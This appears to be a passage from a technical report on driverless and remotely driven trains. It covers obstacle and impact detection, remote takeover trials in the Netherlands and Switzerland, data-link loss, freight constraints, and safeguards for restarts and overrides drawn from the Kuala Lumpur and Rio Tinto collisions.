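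The image-recognition model missed some objects in a separate set of 600 recorded images, mostly distant ones or those in crowded scenes. A more basic limit is that it was trained to recognise only four kinds of object, which do not include fallen trees. In static tests, the team also tried grouping laser measurements into solid shapes without first classifying them, which showed promise and might detect a fallen tree.

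People near the platform edge but behind the safety line triggered false alarms, as did trains on neighbouring tracks in curves. The train often slowed down in stations as a result. This is tolerable for an empty train on its way to a yard, but could be a nuisance on a busy passenger service.

Brandenburger's proposal depends on the automation recognising conditions it cannot handle, the step for which the trial provides the least evidence. The team confirmed that the train brakes when it loses its perception system or its position, but deliberately left out degraded modes, emergencies and infrastructure failures. The tests also did not cover night running or severe weather. The train performed well, but people had chosen the conditions, so its ability to recognise unsuitable ones remains largely unproven.

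### Detecting a collision that the cameras did not prevent

If obstacle detection misses an object, the train can still register the impact and request help. A driver would probably hear or feel the impact. Nuremberg's driverless metro uses a bracket just above the track that folds back when it strikes an object, though this doesn't identify the object.

Herrmann, Chenkov and colleagues tested an electronic alternative on a freight wagon with 42 sensors (*Driving-Over Detection in the Railway Environment*, 2026). The wagon rolled over 60 objects, including steel, wood, roof tiles and animal bones, at 5 to 15 km/h. These impacts were hard to distinguish from the jolts of ordinary running, which were strongest at points. A neural network using vibration measurements classified events with a mean accuracy of 99.6%, compared with 85.3% and 88.6% for two simpler threshold methods. Sensors on the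 wheel bearings worked best, because the suspension damps vibrations before they reach the wagon body.

Accuracy combines false alarms and misses in one number, so it cannot show which error a railway would face. If the network wrongly reported an impact at 0.4% of sets of points, a train crossing 250 sets a day would raise one false alarm a day on average. Herrmann and colleagues gave false alarms extra weight when training the threshold methods, which reduces nuisance stops but may make the methods miss more real impacts. Vibrations also change with speed, so the method needs new tests well above 15 km/h before a main-line railway can rely on it.

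## Taking over a train from a distance

When a driverless train needs help, the person who responds may be at a desk a hundred kilometres away. They cannot feel the train move and may have been doing other work until the takeover request arrived. Remote train operation is new enough that Funke (2026), in *ATO Onboard and Remote Supervision & Control strict formal model demonstrator*, found no common definition of it and had to propose one.

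### From the takeover request to the return to ATO

Suppose a driverless train stops on an open line because dirt on a camera has made its obstacle detection unreliable. A remote takeover then has six steps:

1. The train sends a takeover request, and someone in the control centre accepts it.
2. That person finds the reason for the request and establishes where the train is.
3. The system checks that control may pass to the remote desk.
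4. Control passes, and the levers on the desk take effect.
5. The remote driver moves the train at restricted speed.
6. ATO resumes, or local staff take the train over.

In 2025 NS tested the checks and the transfer on its line between Hengelo and Enschede, using the same train and desk as in its trial of remotely watched ATO, but with the remote driver doing all the driving by hand. *Results of GoA1 remote controlled stabling* (Braakman, Lammers and colleagues, 2026) gives the rules. The train gives control to a remote desk only if the desk has proved its identity and has the right authorisation, no local driver has control, and the data link is healthy. The safety driver on board could take back control by inserting a key, and could override the remote driver at any time by moving a brake lever.

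On a train with nobody on board, ATO and the remote driver could still give conflicting commands, as could a remote driver and recovery staff who have just climbed into the cab. Funke and colleagues therefore want clearly defined conditions for each transfer of control, with ETCS supervising the train throughout. If the Dutch train lost its link and stopped, the desk could regain control only with the power and brake lever at zero. Otherwise, a lever left in a power position could have set the train moving as soon as the link returned.

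The remote driver does not usually need to complete the journey. For freight, Funke and colleagues expect the train to run at limited speed to the next depot. An empty passenger train could go to the nearest station or depot, where local staff would take over. Before ATO resumes, a person or system must check that the original problem is gone. In the example, a train that resumed ATO with its camera still dirty would soon stop again, or might miss an obstacle.

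### How much time there is

A car at 100 km/h covers 278 m in ten seconds and needs steering the whole way. If it stops in its lane, other cars may hit it from behind. A train needs no steering, and automatic train protection (ATP) holds back the trains behind it. If the train stops before it sends a takeover request, a remote operator who needs two minutes to understand the situation delays the passengers by two minutes but does not endanger them.

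Some takeovers are still urgent, such as when a stationary train has smoke on board or is standing on a level crossing, or when a moving train has an overheating axle bearing. A remote driver watching a train under ATO at full speed is in much the same position as the person in the car, because they may have to brake within seconds. Where stopping is safe, a railway can avoid takeovers at speed by having the train stop before it alerts a remote driver.

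### Finding the reason for a request

DLR tested how well people find the reason for a takeover request under time pressure. The conference paper *Situation Awareness in Remote Train Operation* (Schackmann, Dreßler and colleagues, 2025) describes an online experiment with 160 participants, 28 of them working train drivers. Each participant received eight takeover requests at a simulated remote workplace. A video of the workplace followed each request. It lasted ten seconds according to the conference paper and eight according to *Remote Operation in Teleoperated Railways* (Schackmann, 2025), a master's thesis on the same experiment. Participants had five seconds to find and understand the reason for the request, which was in the camera view, the train data or a notification window. The screen then went blank, and they reported the reason.

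The requests came in two blocks of four. In one block, participants worked on a demanding visual search task between requests, and in the other they only monitored the workplace. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to receive either a simple warning tone or an alert that directed attention to the most critical part of the display.

Participants recognised 5.3 of the eight reasons on average. The added task reduced recognition (odds ratio 0.66), and the directed alerts improved it (odds ratio 2.18). Both effects were statistically significant.

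The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. A recognition rate of 70% means odds of 70 to 30, or 2.33. Multiplying these odds by an odds ratio of 0.66 gives 1.54, which is a recognition rate of about 61%. So the added task cut the odds by a third but the recognition rate by much less. If people recognised 57% of reasons after a plain tone, an odds ratio of 2.18 would raise this to about 74%. These starting rates are illustrative, but they fit the overall average.

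Schackmann reports that directed alerts helped with or without the added task. If the effects of the alert and the task multiply, the odds of recognising the reason are 1.44 times as high for someone who is doing other work and gets a directed alert as for someone who is only monitoring and hears a tone.

However, the added task improved general situation awareness, which means knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Once in each block, the researchers blanked the display and asked for 16 pieces of information about the situation. Participants got 52% right on average. Their scores were about 5.5 percentage points higher in the block with the added task, or almost one more correct answer out of 16.

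Schackmann and colleagues suggest that the added task kept people alert, so they took in more of the display, but that people then lost time switching back from the task. They lost this time in the first few seconds after a request, when they had to find the reason for it. An operator can therefore know the train's speed and surroundings quite well and still miss why it needs help. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not measure alertness or switching time separately.

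Participants rated their workload at 134 with the added task and 119 without it, on the DLR scale, where 100 is ideal. Drivers who monitored ATO in DLR's cab simulator had averaged 66. With eight requests in one session, participants were busier than most remote operators would be, so the results may not apply to a request that comes after three quiet hours.

The 28 train drivers recognised no more of the reasons than the other participants. They scored about 6 points higher on the situation awareness questions when they had no added task, but the difference was not significant and the group was small. Participants also did not have to drive a train afterwards, so the experiment is weak evidence that remote drivers would not need driving experience.

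The results support giving operators other work between calls, as in DLR's on-call workplace, provided that the alert points to the reason for the call. This requires the automation to identify the reason. A train that has detected smoke can direct the operator to the right camera, but a train that has lost track of its position may be unable to determine why. Schackmann and colleagues did not test alerts that pointed to the wrong place, which could be worse than a plain tone.

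### What remote drivers could see and do

Two field trials, both with a safety driver on board, tested what happens once a remote driver has control. In the Swiss trial, 24 drivers from Swiss Federal Railways (SBB) drove a locomotive around the Mülligen shunting yard in Zurich from an office elsewhere in the city. *HTO Analysis on Remote Shunting Operations* (Dreßler, Brandenburger and colleagues, 2025) reports the results.

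| | Dutch trial | Swiss trial |
|---|---|---|
| Period | June to September 2025 | February and March 2024 |
| Vehicle | Passenger train without passengers | Locomotive |
| Route | 8 km of main line, with yards at both ends | Shunting yard |
| Maximum speed | 125 km/h | 30 km/h |
| Amount of driving | 92 runs, about 750 km in 18 hours | 36 sessions |
| Usual delay | 150 to 200 milliseconds | 500 to 750 milliseconds |
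| Response to a lost link | Full service brake after 2 seconds | Power off after 1 second, service brake after 3 |

The Swiss drivers had a panoramic picture from three cameras in the cab, and a fourth camera showed the area just in front of the locomotive. They completed most of the 12 scenarios. They always noticed an orange safety vest on the track, on average from 122 m away. But they detected a brake shoe, a small device that staff place on the rail to hold vehicles, in only about one case in five. In most of the other cases, the safety driver braked first.

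When drivers did detect the brake shoe in time, the locomotive was 43 m away from it on average. At 30 km/h, a locomotive that brakes at 0.9 metres per second squared needs about 60 m to stop if the driver takes two seconds to react and the picture is 0.75 seconds old. To stop within 43 m, it could go no faster than about 24 km/h. Many of the drivers slowed down and moved forward cautiously, which they found tiring.

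A remote driver who takes over a stationary train also has to work out where it is. The Swiss drivers could name the correct track or signal in only 65% of cases, even with a track plan. Some also had a display showing the yard and the routes already set, but it made no measurable difference. A driver on the locomotive could look back, or get out and read the track number. In one scenario, the relevant signal was behind the front of the locomotive. All the drivers realised they had to call the traffic controller, but about a third could not say precisely where the locomotive was. The controller might then authorise the wrong movement. One driver suggested a replay function to show how the vehicle had reached its position.

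The Dutch drivers quickly learned to accelerate and brake but found it difficult to judge distance. They tried to stop at a platform marker at Enschede Kennispark station, which disappeared from the camera picture as they approached. The average error was only 0.3 m, probably because stops before and beyond the marker cancelled out, but some trains stopped more than 20 m away. Such errors matter less in an open yard than in front of a buffer stop. In the Swiss trial, safety drivers intervened three times because a locomotive was approaching a buffer stop too fast.

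Several Dutch drivers also reached 132 km/h where the limit was 125, explaining that they could not feel the acceleration. Three reported a higher workload from processing information, and this workload did not fall during the day. Braakman and colleagues describe seven drivers' answers about motion sickness. Two had mild symptoms, and three had some discomfort that may have had other causes. In Switzerland, drivers found every group of tasks harder than on a locomotive, and the extra mental effort came mainly from gathering information. They gave the system an average usability score of 64 out of 100, slightly below the usual average of 68.

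In a small Dutch test, the safety driver on the train recognised signals earlier than the remote driver did. The cameras made red and yellow hard to distinguish. Some steady signal lamps also appeared to flicker, which matters because a flashing signal has a different meaning. Better cameras could solve some of these problems.

Confusion between red and yellow contributed to the most serious event of the trial. A remote driver who had already completed several runs had just been complimented on their progress. The train left Enschede ten minutes early, so the research leader added a stop at Kennispark. After that stop, the train came to a yellow signal, which is very unusual on this route. The remote driver braked a little, as ATP required, but later said they had not consciously noticed the signal. They then mistook the next signal, which was red, for yellow and announced it as yellow. By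 the time they realised their mistake, the safety driver was already braking, and the train stopped at a safe distance from the signal.

Braakman and colleagues count one safety intervention in their summary but describe two in their results. In the second, a remote driver failed to recognise a flashing yellow signal. At a rate of two interventions in 92 runs, a yard with 46 such movements a day would need about one a day. All the remote drivers were on their first day, so experienced ones would probably need fewer. But the trial deliberately left out equipment failures and emergencies, the main reasons for a remote takeover.

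### Delay and loss of the data link

At 125 km/h, a train travels 7 m in 200 milliseconds and 42 m in 1.2 seconds, the longest delay in the Dutch trial. Braakman, van Schadewijk and Lammers (2026) report in *Training guidelines, operational guidelines and instructions, training material* that earlier simulator studies by NS found no serious effect on driving with delays of up to 600 milliseconds and a slight decline at 1,000. The usual delay in the field was much shorter, so the drivers' difficulties probably had more to do with the pictures and the missing sense of movement than with the delay.

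The Swiss team aimed to keep the delay to 500 milliseconds or less, but it was longer. *Analyses of all data collected during the tests* (Albers, Braakman and de Ruiter, 2026) reports that the team found constant changes in the delay more troublesome than a longer delay. A driver can learn to brake half a second early, but can't learn to allow for a delay that keeps changing. For remotely driven cars, one proposed standard is a delay below 250 milliseconds that varies by less than 150 milliseconds. Trains may tolerate more because they run on a fixed track under ATP.

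If the link fails after a command to accelerate, a train that kept obeying that command could exceed its speed limit. The Dutch train therefore cancels all commands from the desk after two seconds without a signal and applies the full service brake until it stops. With the automatic emergency braking that Funke and colleagues want, nobody needs to be on board to deal with this particular failure.

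A shorter wait before braking when the link fails causes more unnecessary stops, but a longer one lets the train run further without a driver. With a two-second wait and braking at 0.9 metres per second squared, a train at 30 km/h stops about 55 m after the link fails. At 125 km/h it needs about 740 m, including 69 m before the brakes come on. Restricting the train's speed after a takeover therefore limits the danger from a lost link as well as from obstacles that the driver sees late.

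The train also needs to react to a poor link before the link fails. Neither trial had an automatic response to poor picture quality, and in the Dutch trial the video sometimes deteriorated even though the delay stayed too short to trigger the brakes. Albers and colleagues propose a low-performance state between available and unavailable. In their example, the system would be fully available with a delay of up to 500 milliseconds, in the low-performance state up to 1,000, and unavailable above that or if the average stayed above 500 for more than five seconds. The desk could display the current state to the driver. Braakman and colleagues suggest temporary speed limits when the network deteriorates.

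A music festival with 17,500 visitors near Enschede station overloaded the mobile network and made remote driving impossible. An operator could ask the network provider to reserve capacity. If the link still fails, somebody has to travel to the train unless an attendant can drive it, perhaps with a tablet.

### Why the Dutch train still needed a driver on board

NS needed a safety driver on the train to do more than supervise the prototype. The remote driver could not carry out brake tests or operate the main circuit breaker, and some warning lights and sounds did not reach the desk. A system that warns drivers when they approach a red signal too fast raised two alerts during the trial, but only in the cab. The safety driver also took over the dead-man's device, which stops the train if the driver fails to respond. The desk had a button for this instead of the usual pedal, and it had caused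 repeated emergency braking on the first day. When a coupling developed a mechanical fault in a related test, the safety driver had to fix it on the spot.

The remote driver also had no safety voice link. They could talk to the safety driver over Microsoft Teams, but the signaller's calls still went to the railway radio in the cab, where nobody would have answered them on a train with no one on board.

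Funke and colleagues want dispatchers to be guaranteed an answer and to be able to call in the usual way, without first having to find out whether a train has a driver on board. The remote driver must always be able to call the dispatcher and, on passenger trains, the attendant and the passengers. Forwarding a call can delay it or reduce its quality, so any system that forwards calls needs an analysis of both effects.

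Emergency alerts that go to all trains near an incident need particular care, because they must be routed by the train's position rather than the remote operator's. If a train near Hengelo is controlled from a desk in Utrecht, an alert for the Hengelo area must reach that desk without significant delay.

Funke and colleagues propose a first version for shunting passenger trains, in which a remote driver moves an empty train from one place to another while local staff still prepare and couple it. It would need a remote ETCS display and a safe data connection as well as the voice link. This version would not be enough for a driverless train that fails far from any staff, because the remote driver might have to restart its systems or change the active cab before reversing.

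Depots are an easier place to begin because speeds are low and staff are close by if the link fails. Funke and colleagues report that a trial at the Holtet tram depot in Oslo completed all its tests of remote preparation, braking and driving.

### Training remote drivers

NS gave its remote drivers little training because they were all already qualified on the train and the route. They received a written briefing two working days ahead and a 30-minute explanation at the desk. They then made three coached runs of about ten minutes each, with less help each time. Braakman and colleagues found that drivers picked up the basic controls quickly but still had trouble judging distances and braking from high speed to a standstill. The lowest brake setting on the desk braked harder than the same setting in the cab. A better desk would remove that difference, so drivers would not have to adjust to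 it.

Drivers stopped more accurately after the crew on board told them how far they had previously stopped from the marker, but they would not have this feedback in ordinary service. Knowing the route also helped, because drivers who knew it well could zoom in on places where they expected a signal or a hazard. A remote driver responsible for a large area may rarely have driven on some of its lines, so the railway would have to provide this knowledge in another way.

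Braakman and colleagues also cite a study of remotely driven cars in Las Vegas, where safety drivers had to intervene much less often as remote drivers gained experience over their first 400 km. After that, the improvement levelled off. The Dutch drivers made at most ten runs each, or about 80 km. If trains are at all similar, these drivers were still early in their learning, and trained remote drivers can probably do better than the trial results suggest.

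The training did not cover most of what a takeover after a failure would require. Braakman and colleagues list topics for later courses, including how to verify the train's location, identify the signal that applies to it and agree with the traffic controller on exactly which movement is meant. Drivers would also have to recognise a derailment or a divided train from a desk. A simulator seems the obvious place to practise these skills.

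Trainers noticed that drivers were tired after about four hours of runs and breaks, although a normal shift lasts eight to ten hours. New equipment and constant observation may explain some of the tiredness. Until studies cover longer periods, a railway should not assume that someone can drive remotely for a full shift.

### Freight trains

Freight trains are harder to drive remotely because the driver has to manage the forces between the wagons. Funke and colleagues put the limit of ordinary European screw couplings at about 450 kilonewtons. Accelerating 2,000 tonnes of wagons at just over 0.2 metres per second squared takes that much force, so a sudden jolt can overload a coupling even at low speed. The Swiss drivers, who controlled only a locomotive, found it hard to sense gradients and movement from a desk. To control a train with a kilometre of wagons, a remote driver would need displays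 or automatic limits to replace what a driver in the cab can feel.

The locomotive's electric brake is the preferred way to slow the train, but it has limits at both high and low speeds and may fail if the power supply does. Near the end of its movement authority, the train therefore also needs the air brake, whose release time varies and whose effect depends on the train's length, load and settings. In tank wagons, liquid can surge when the train brakes or loses power suddenly. Funke and colleagues do not expect trains with tank wagons to be among the first to run without a driver.

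The locomotives also vary, and some are more than 40 years old. Many have no standard connection through which a computer could control their brakes or power. The wagons may also lack a continuous data line, which limits the information the train can send about itself. In yards and sidings, people work close to locomotives, so a driverless locomotive needs lights and sounds to warn them before it moves, and a safe way for staff to board and take control.

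A low speed limit after a takeover makes the forces easier to manage, which is one reason to use remote driving on freight trains only as a fallback. Funke and colleagues conclude that this fallback must be ready at the same time as GoA4. Without it, a freight train whose automation fails could block the line until a driver reaches it.

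## Restarting a stopped train and overriding its protection

Before a remote driver or a recovery crew can move a stopped train, someone must decide that it may move. Equipment can stop a train when it detects a danger, but it often cannot establish that the danger has passed. If whoever decides is wrong, the train may set off with less protection than it had before it stopped.

### What a person may release and what nobody may

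Under the British principles for GoA4, a train that has stopped for an obstacle may not continue until an authorised person has recorded the suspected cause, how it was resolved, and that it is safe to continue. The Office of Rail and Road asks for the same record after doors repeatedly fail to close and after someone opens a door without authorisation. Before a train passes a known fire, the authorised person must instead record the suspected cause of the fire and that it poses no risk to the train.

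The word "suspected" allows for uncertainty, since a controller may never find out whether a detector reacted to a plastic sheet or to nothing. The principles do not specify how much evidence is enough. A false alarm is particularly awkward to record because there is no obstacle to remove, and the controller has to explain why the train stopped as if there were one.

The rule for obstructed doors is stricter. An authorised person may reset the doors for another closing attempt, but nobody may move the train until the system has proved them closed and locked. This difference is reasonable because working out why an obstacle detector reacted takes judgement, whereas a person's opinion adds little when a sensor can measure whether a door is locked.

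The strict rule is hard to follow when a door or its sensor breaks, because the train would have to stay at the platform. Railways therefore isolate the faulty door so that it no longer prevents the train from moving. On 2 April 2025 a driverless metro train left Chatswood station in Sydney with a door open. It reached 99 km/h before it stopped in the tunnel so that someone could close the door by hand. The Office of the National Rail Safety Regulator (ONRSR) enquired into the door isolation procedure, staff training and communication. It also examined the traction interlocking, which should prevent a train from drawing power while a door is open. At 1 metre per second squared, a train reaches 99 km/h in under half a minute, so a controller has little time to notice such a mistake. Staff should therefore lock and test a faulty door before isolating it.

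### Moving a failed train and reopening the line

The train operator and the infrastructure manager must agree in advance what to do when a train loses power, stalls or has a control failure. Their plan can either let the train limp home or make the train and the track safe for staff to approach. The voice link to every carriage must keep working for as long as the worst foreseeable incident might last.

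Once the passengers have left, the British principles permit three ways of recovering the train.

| Method | Who drives | How the driver sees the track | Speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Console on the failed train | An authorised person on board | Through the front of the train | A maximum set in advance |
| Remote driving | An authorised person in the control room | A clear view ahead, in practice from cameras | A maximum set in advance |
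| Recovery train | The driver of the recovery train | Cameras on the failed train, or an assistant at its front | None stated |

The Office of Rail and Road gives no figures for the two maximum speeds. After a collision in Kuala Lumpur in 2021, the city's metro operator limited trains under manual control to 20 km/h. A driver who takes two seconds to react and brakes at 0.9 metres per second squared can stop from that speed in about 28 m, which is within the range of good lights in a tunnel.

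It is odd that the principles set no limit for the recovery train, because its driver may be pushing the failed train from behind. The driver would then be unable to see past the failed train and would depend on a camera link or an assistant's voice. A railway that uses this method should set its own limit, and the driver should stop at once if contact is lost.

Removing the train does not show that the line is clear, so the principles also require checks before unattended passenger service resumes.

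| Reason for the interruption | Check before normal unattended service |
|---|---|
| No unattended running for more than 24 hours | A train that is attended or has no passengers covers the whole line |
| Part of the line closed for repair, maintenance or upgrading | A train without passengers runs through that part |
| An accident or incident | A competent person declares the section fit; the first unattended train may then run through it at restricted speed |

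If the checking train is itself unattended, it must go slowly enough to stop before reaching any obstacle it detects. The Dutch GoA4 train, with its 50 m detection range, could do this from 34 km/h. At that speed, checking a 20 km line would take about 35 minutes, so the check has to start well before the line opens. After an incident, the principles do not require the first train to be empty. If it carries passengers, their main protection against unnoticed damage or debris is the restricted speed and the competent person's declaration.

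### Why recovery is hazardous

Automatic train protection (ATP) keeps trains apart, but a recovery train has to touch the train it is collecting. Somebody must therefore use an override, a human command that sets aside what the automation or its protection would otherwise do. This allows a movement that would put the trains on a collision course in normal service.

A failed train may also stop reporting its position. The control centre then has to rely on what a driver says over the radio, while other trains keep running automatically at normal speed. Those trains may have nobody on board who could see the failed train and brake.

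Controllers on conventional railways have similar difficulties. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Ore train collision near Cloncurry final report* concerns a collision in which the controller had allowed a second train to proceed further. The controller had few independent ways to check that the track was clear, so safety depended more heavily on the second train's crew seeing an obstruction in time. On a driverless railway, it would depend on the train's obstacle detection, if it had any.

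Pressure to get trains moving makes mistakes more likely. In February 2020 a truck struck a cable at a level crossing near Wallan, in the Australian state of Victoria, and started a fire that damaged signalling equipment. The signals went to red, as they should. Controllers had to instruct each driver verbally to pass through at reduced speed, which caused congestion. The track manager improvised a new procedure to replace this one, without a formal risk assessment. ONRSR found that, 17 days after the fire, a driver who did not know of the latest changes took a set of points too fast. The train derailed, killing two rail workers.

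The equipment at Wallan had reached its safe state, and the accident resulted from how people tried to keep trains running afterwards. A railway should therefore plan for long periods of degraded operation as carefully as for the failure itself. The plan should include how quickly delays will build up and who may change the rules to reduce them.

### The Kelana Jaya collision

On 24 May 2021 two driverless trains collided on the Kelana Jaya metro line in Kuala Lumpur. Malaysia's transport minister, Wee Ka Siong, presented an official investigation committee's findings on 10 June. The fullest account of his press conference is Mohsen (2021), *Communication breakdown led to LRT crash, probe concludes*.

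Each train had two onboard control computers, one as a backup for the other. At 6.26 pm one of Train 40's computers failed. Staff took the passengers off, and the backup drove the empty train towards the depot. At 8.13 pm the backup also failed and lost contact with the control centre, so the train stopped between KLCC and Kampung Baru stations. A hostler, the operator's term for someone who drives these trains by hand when necessary, went to reset the computers. The hostler was then to drive the train south to a point near Dang Wangi station, where automatic train operation (ATO) could resume.

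The control centre had reserved the route for manual driving, which kept other trains out of it. Train 81 waited at KLCC for about 10 minutes. According to the minister's statement in Malay Mail (2021), it then received clearance to leave without accurate confirmation that Train 40 was back under ATO. The hostler was still driving Train 40 manually, heading north towards KLCC. The trains collided in the tunnel at 8.33 pm. The collision injured all 213 passengers on Train 81, 47 of them seriously, according to New Straits Times' *Systemic upgrade of LRT underway* (2021).

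The hostler had not reported the numbers that mark each section of track, and the controllers had not asked for them. Controllers could have used the numbers to locate the train, and two successive numbers would have been enough to show that it was going the wrong way. Wee suggested that conditions in the tunnel might have made the numbers hard to identify.

At Fort Totten in Washington, the control system had stopped detecting a train without anybody knowing. In Kuala Lumpur, the staff knew that Train 40 had failed and put suitable protection in place, but then removed it because they assumed the recovery had gone to plan. In Free Malaysia Today's *Poor signal, delays pushed LRT driver to ignore SOPs* (2021), the operator's chief executive, Norlia Noah, blamed poor radio reception and pressure from delays. She said that both the hostler and the control centre had followed the procedures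 at first. Holding Train 81 for another 10 minutes would have taken about 36 hours of its passengers' time in total, which would have been worth it to find out where the other train was.

The operator soon required two hostlers on manually driven trains in the underground section, and required the hostler and the control centre to make sure that the train was facing the right way. Other trains must now stop farther from a failed one, and staff practise their emergency response every Sunday evening. These changes are sensible, but most rely on people following procedures, which is what had broken down. In Free Malaysia Today's *Report on LRT crash not deep enough, says expert* (2021), a transport expert asked how anybody could be certain that staff would follow the new rules. The expert also complained that the public had not learned which procedures staff had ignored, or why the control centre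 could not detect that the trains were going to collide.

The committee's 23 recommendations included two changes to equipment: better electronic detection of trains that have lost contact with the control centre, and a "hot button" to simplify the controllers' command of trains in a critical situation. A year after the collision, The Star's *All short and medium-term LRT improvements already implemented, says Transport Ministry* (2022) reported that the operator had completed 16 of the 23 and that only long-term measures remained. Judging by the order in which New Straits Times listed the recommendations, both equipment changes were among the seven not yet completed.

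### Rio Tinto's collision of May 2024

Rio Tinto's iron-ore railway in Western Australia has run driverless trains since 2018, using a system called AutoHaul. A loaded train can have three locomotives and 240 wagons. Shortly after midnight on 13 May 2024, a driverless train hit stationary loaded wagons about 80 km from Karratha. Reuters' *Rio Tinto says a driverless iron-ore train derailed in Western Australia* (2024) reported damage to 22 wagons and three locomotives, and no injuries. It was the third derailment of a driverless Rio Tinto train in the region within a year, according to The Nightly's *Rio Tinto gets green light for $9.2b Simandou investment*, and cost the company about six days of rail capacity.

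*A catastrophic failure of safety systems* (2024), by the workers' union, the Mining and Energy Union, gives the most detailed account. At 8.05 pm the previous evening, a driverless train had split between its 18th and 19th wagons after applying too much power over the top of a hill. Drivers set out from three places to recover it. They took the front away and brought up relief locomotives to collect the remaining 222 wagons. While they were preparing to couple the locomotives at the northern end, a mayday call on the radio warned of a possible collision. A second loaded train then ran into the southern end.

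Rio Tinto, the union and ONRSR have described the accident differently.

| Question | Rio Tinto | Mining and Energy Union | ONRSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| What hit the wagons? | A driverless train | A second loaded driverless train, coming from the south | Reportedly the recovery train, according to its first statement |
| Was anyone nearby? | Nobody in the vicinity | Six workers at the northern end | No comment in its first statement |
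| What was the cause? | Under investigation; the company expressed confidence in its signalling, AutoHaul and procedures | Controllers sent an override to the wrong train | Enquiries into the signalling and whether staff followed it; no known finding |

The union is probably right on the first question. Rio Tinto also described the moving train as driverless, while the relief locomotives had drivers. ONRSR was passing on an early report on the day of the accident.

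The disagreement about people nearby may partly concern the meaning of "vicinity". If each wagon is about 10 m long, 222 of them stretch more than 2 km, so the workers were a long way from the impact. But two of them were on the train that was hit, and a different fault could have required them to work at its southern end. The union's first statement, *Workers lucky to be alive after automated Rio Tinto iron ore train* (2024), put the number of workers at five and called the company's claim untrue.

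The cause is harder to establish. The union believes that controllers meant to send a command called the "On-Site" override to the relief locomotives but sent it to the loaded train to the south. It says the company introduced this override after an earlier collision at Marandoo so that recovery locomotives could approach a disabled train more safely. A driver who receives the override has to contact the worker in charge of coupling and stop short of the protected area. If the driver does not respond within 30 seconds, the brakes come on. According to the union, a supervisor also has to check and approve the command before controllers send it.

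If this is correct, the override was safe only when a driver was on board to take over keeping the trains apart. On a driverless train, it would have removed that protection without replacing it. The union does not explain why the 30-second brake did not stop the train, or say whether the function worked with nobody on board.

Rio Tinto suspended the override during the investigation, according to a newspaper report cited in Trains' *Australian mining railroad reopens after autonomous train collision* (2024). The union regards the suspension as tacit confirmation of its account. The suspension is some evidence that the company suspected the procedure, but a careful company might do the same if it thought only that the override could have been involved. Rio Tinto rejected the union's claims, according to the summary of Mining Monthly's *Latest Pilbara train crash caused by "catastrophic failure"*.

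The union's times also raise the question of why the control centre did not stop the train in time. The union puts the mayday call at around 12.10 am and the collision at about 12.23 am. A train at 60 km/h covers 13 km in 13 minutes, so if the times are roughly right, somebody recognised the danger while the train was still far enough away to stop. Either the controllers did not know which train to stop, or they had no effective way to stop it, or the union's times are wrong.

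The Australian Transport Safety Bureau did not take up the case, according to Mining Monthly's *Rio Tinto in the clear with ATSB but ONRSR still on case*. ONRSR does not appear to have published a finding, more than two years after the collision. Its 2024–25 annual report describes charges over three other accidents and says 33 investigations were still open in June 2025, but does not name this collision among its key cases. The claim about the override therefore remains an allegation, though a detailed and plausible one.

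The British principles, which apply to passenger railways, would normally stop unattended trains from running where people have to work close to them. A freight railway could adopt the same rule by blocking the track on both sides of a disabled train before anybody approaches it. This would protect the crew from a train behind them, whatever command the controllers sent to the relief locomotives.

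### Safeguards for restarts and overrides

Staff can mistake one train for another even when standing next to it, and a controller choosing from a list of train numbers has even fewer clues. In 2018 a rail gang went to help the driver of a stopped ore train belonging to BHP, another mining company in the same region, and started applying handbrakes to the wrong train. The train that needed them ran away without its driver for more than 90 km before staff in Perth deliberately derailed it, according to The New Daily's *Handbrakes applied to wrong BHP iron ore train before Pilbara runaway derailment* (2019).

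An override should therefore include facts that the receiving train can check. If the command is for a locomotive standing in a particular siding, a train 20 km away should reject it. A train should also reject any override that depends on a driver if no driver has logged on. If the union's account of the Rio Tinto collision is right, either check would probably have prevented the crash. The equivalent for a manually driven train is to move forward a short way, stop, and report the next section number before going further. In Kuala Lumpur, this would have shown within a few hundred metres at most that the train was going the wrong way, assuming the hostler could read the numbers.

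A second person can catch some of the remaining mistakes. ATSB's *Multiple factors allowed opposing trains to enter same section of Melbourne track* describes a near-collision on a line where one person could issue an order to proceed with caution without anyone else validating it. The investigators recommended building checks into such safety-critical decisions. The British restart rules require a record but do not explicitly require a second person.

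The benefit depends on how independent the second check is. Suppose a controller selects the wrong train once in 1,000 overrides. If a supervisor catches nine in ten of these errors, the wrong train receives a command once in 10,000 overrides. If the supervisor looks at the same screen, trusts the controller and catches only one in ten, the rate is about one in 1,100. Rio Tinto already required a supervisor's approval, according to the union, so a second signature may have made little difference there. The check would be better if the second person used other evidence, such as a call to the driver expecting the override. The second hostler in Kuala Lumpur is a partial improvement, since that person is free to look for track markers but sits in the same dark tunnel with the same poor radio.

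Some mistakes will get past both people, so an override should release as little as possible. It could apply to one train, for one movement, up to a fixed point and at low speed, and expire after a few minutes. Everything else would remain under ATP. When the Kuala Lumpur controllers lifted the route reservation, they released a passenger train into the whole section. They could have kept the area around Train 40's last confirmed position reserved and released only the track leading up to that area, though the hostler would also have had to stay within it.

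A low speed limit on the manually driven train would not have been enough. At 20 km/h its driver can stop in about 28 m, but an oncoming automatic train at 60 km/h needs about 154 m and will not start braking if ATP has no information about the first train. The wider protected zone that the operator introduced is therefore more valuable than the speed limit. Controllers also need a simple command that stops every train approaching an area, because in an emergency they may not have time to work out which train is the threat.

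It is safer for a train to keep its normal protection until someone acknowledges the override command, and to treat no answer as a refusal. If the driver has not acknowledged the command after 30 seconds, a train moving at 60 km/h may already have travelled 500 m.

The record of reasons works best if staff have to complete it before the train can move. Bainbridge's warning about log-keeping applies because a tired controller can type "object removed, safe to continue" without checking anything. Specific fields are harder to fill in carelessly. A form for releasing Train 81 might have required the section number where Train 40 was standing, its direction, the time of the last radio contact and the name of the person who confirmed that ATO had resumed. The controllers did not have the section number, and would have had to ask for it if the system had kept the reservation in place until they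 entered it.

The system should also log which train received each override, who approved it and how the train responded. Rio Tinto may well have such a log, and publishing the relevant entries could settle whether the override went to the wrong train.

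## What staff on board contribute to a train that can run without them

Some metros put an attendant on every train on a line that could run with nobody on board. If a train stops, the attendant is already there, while a recovery crew may take half an hour or more to reach it.

### Why some metros keep attendants

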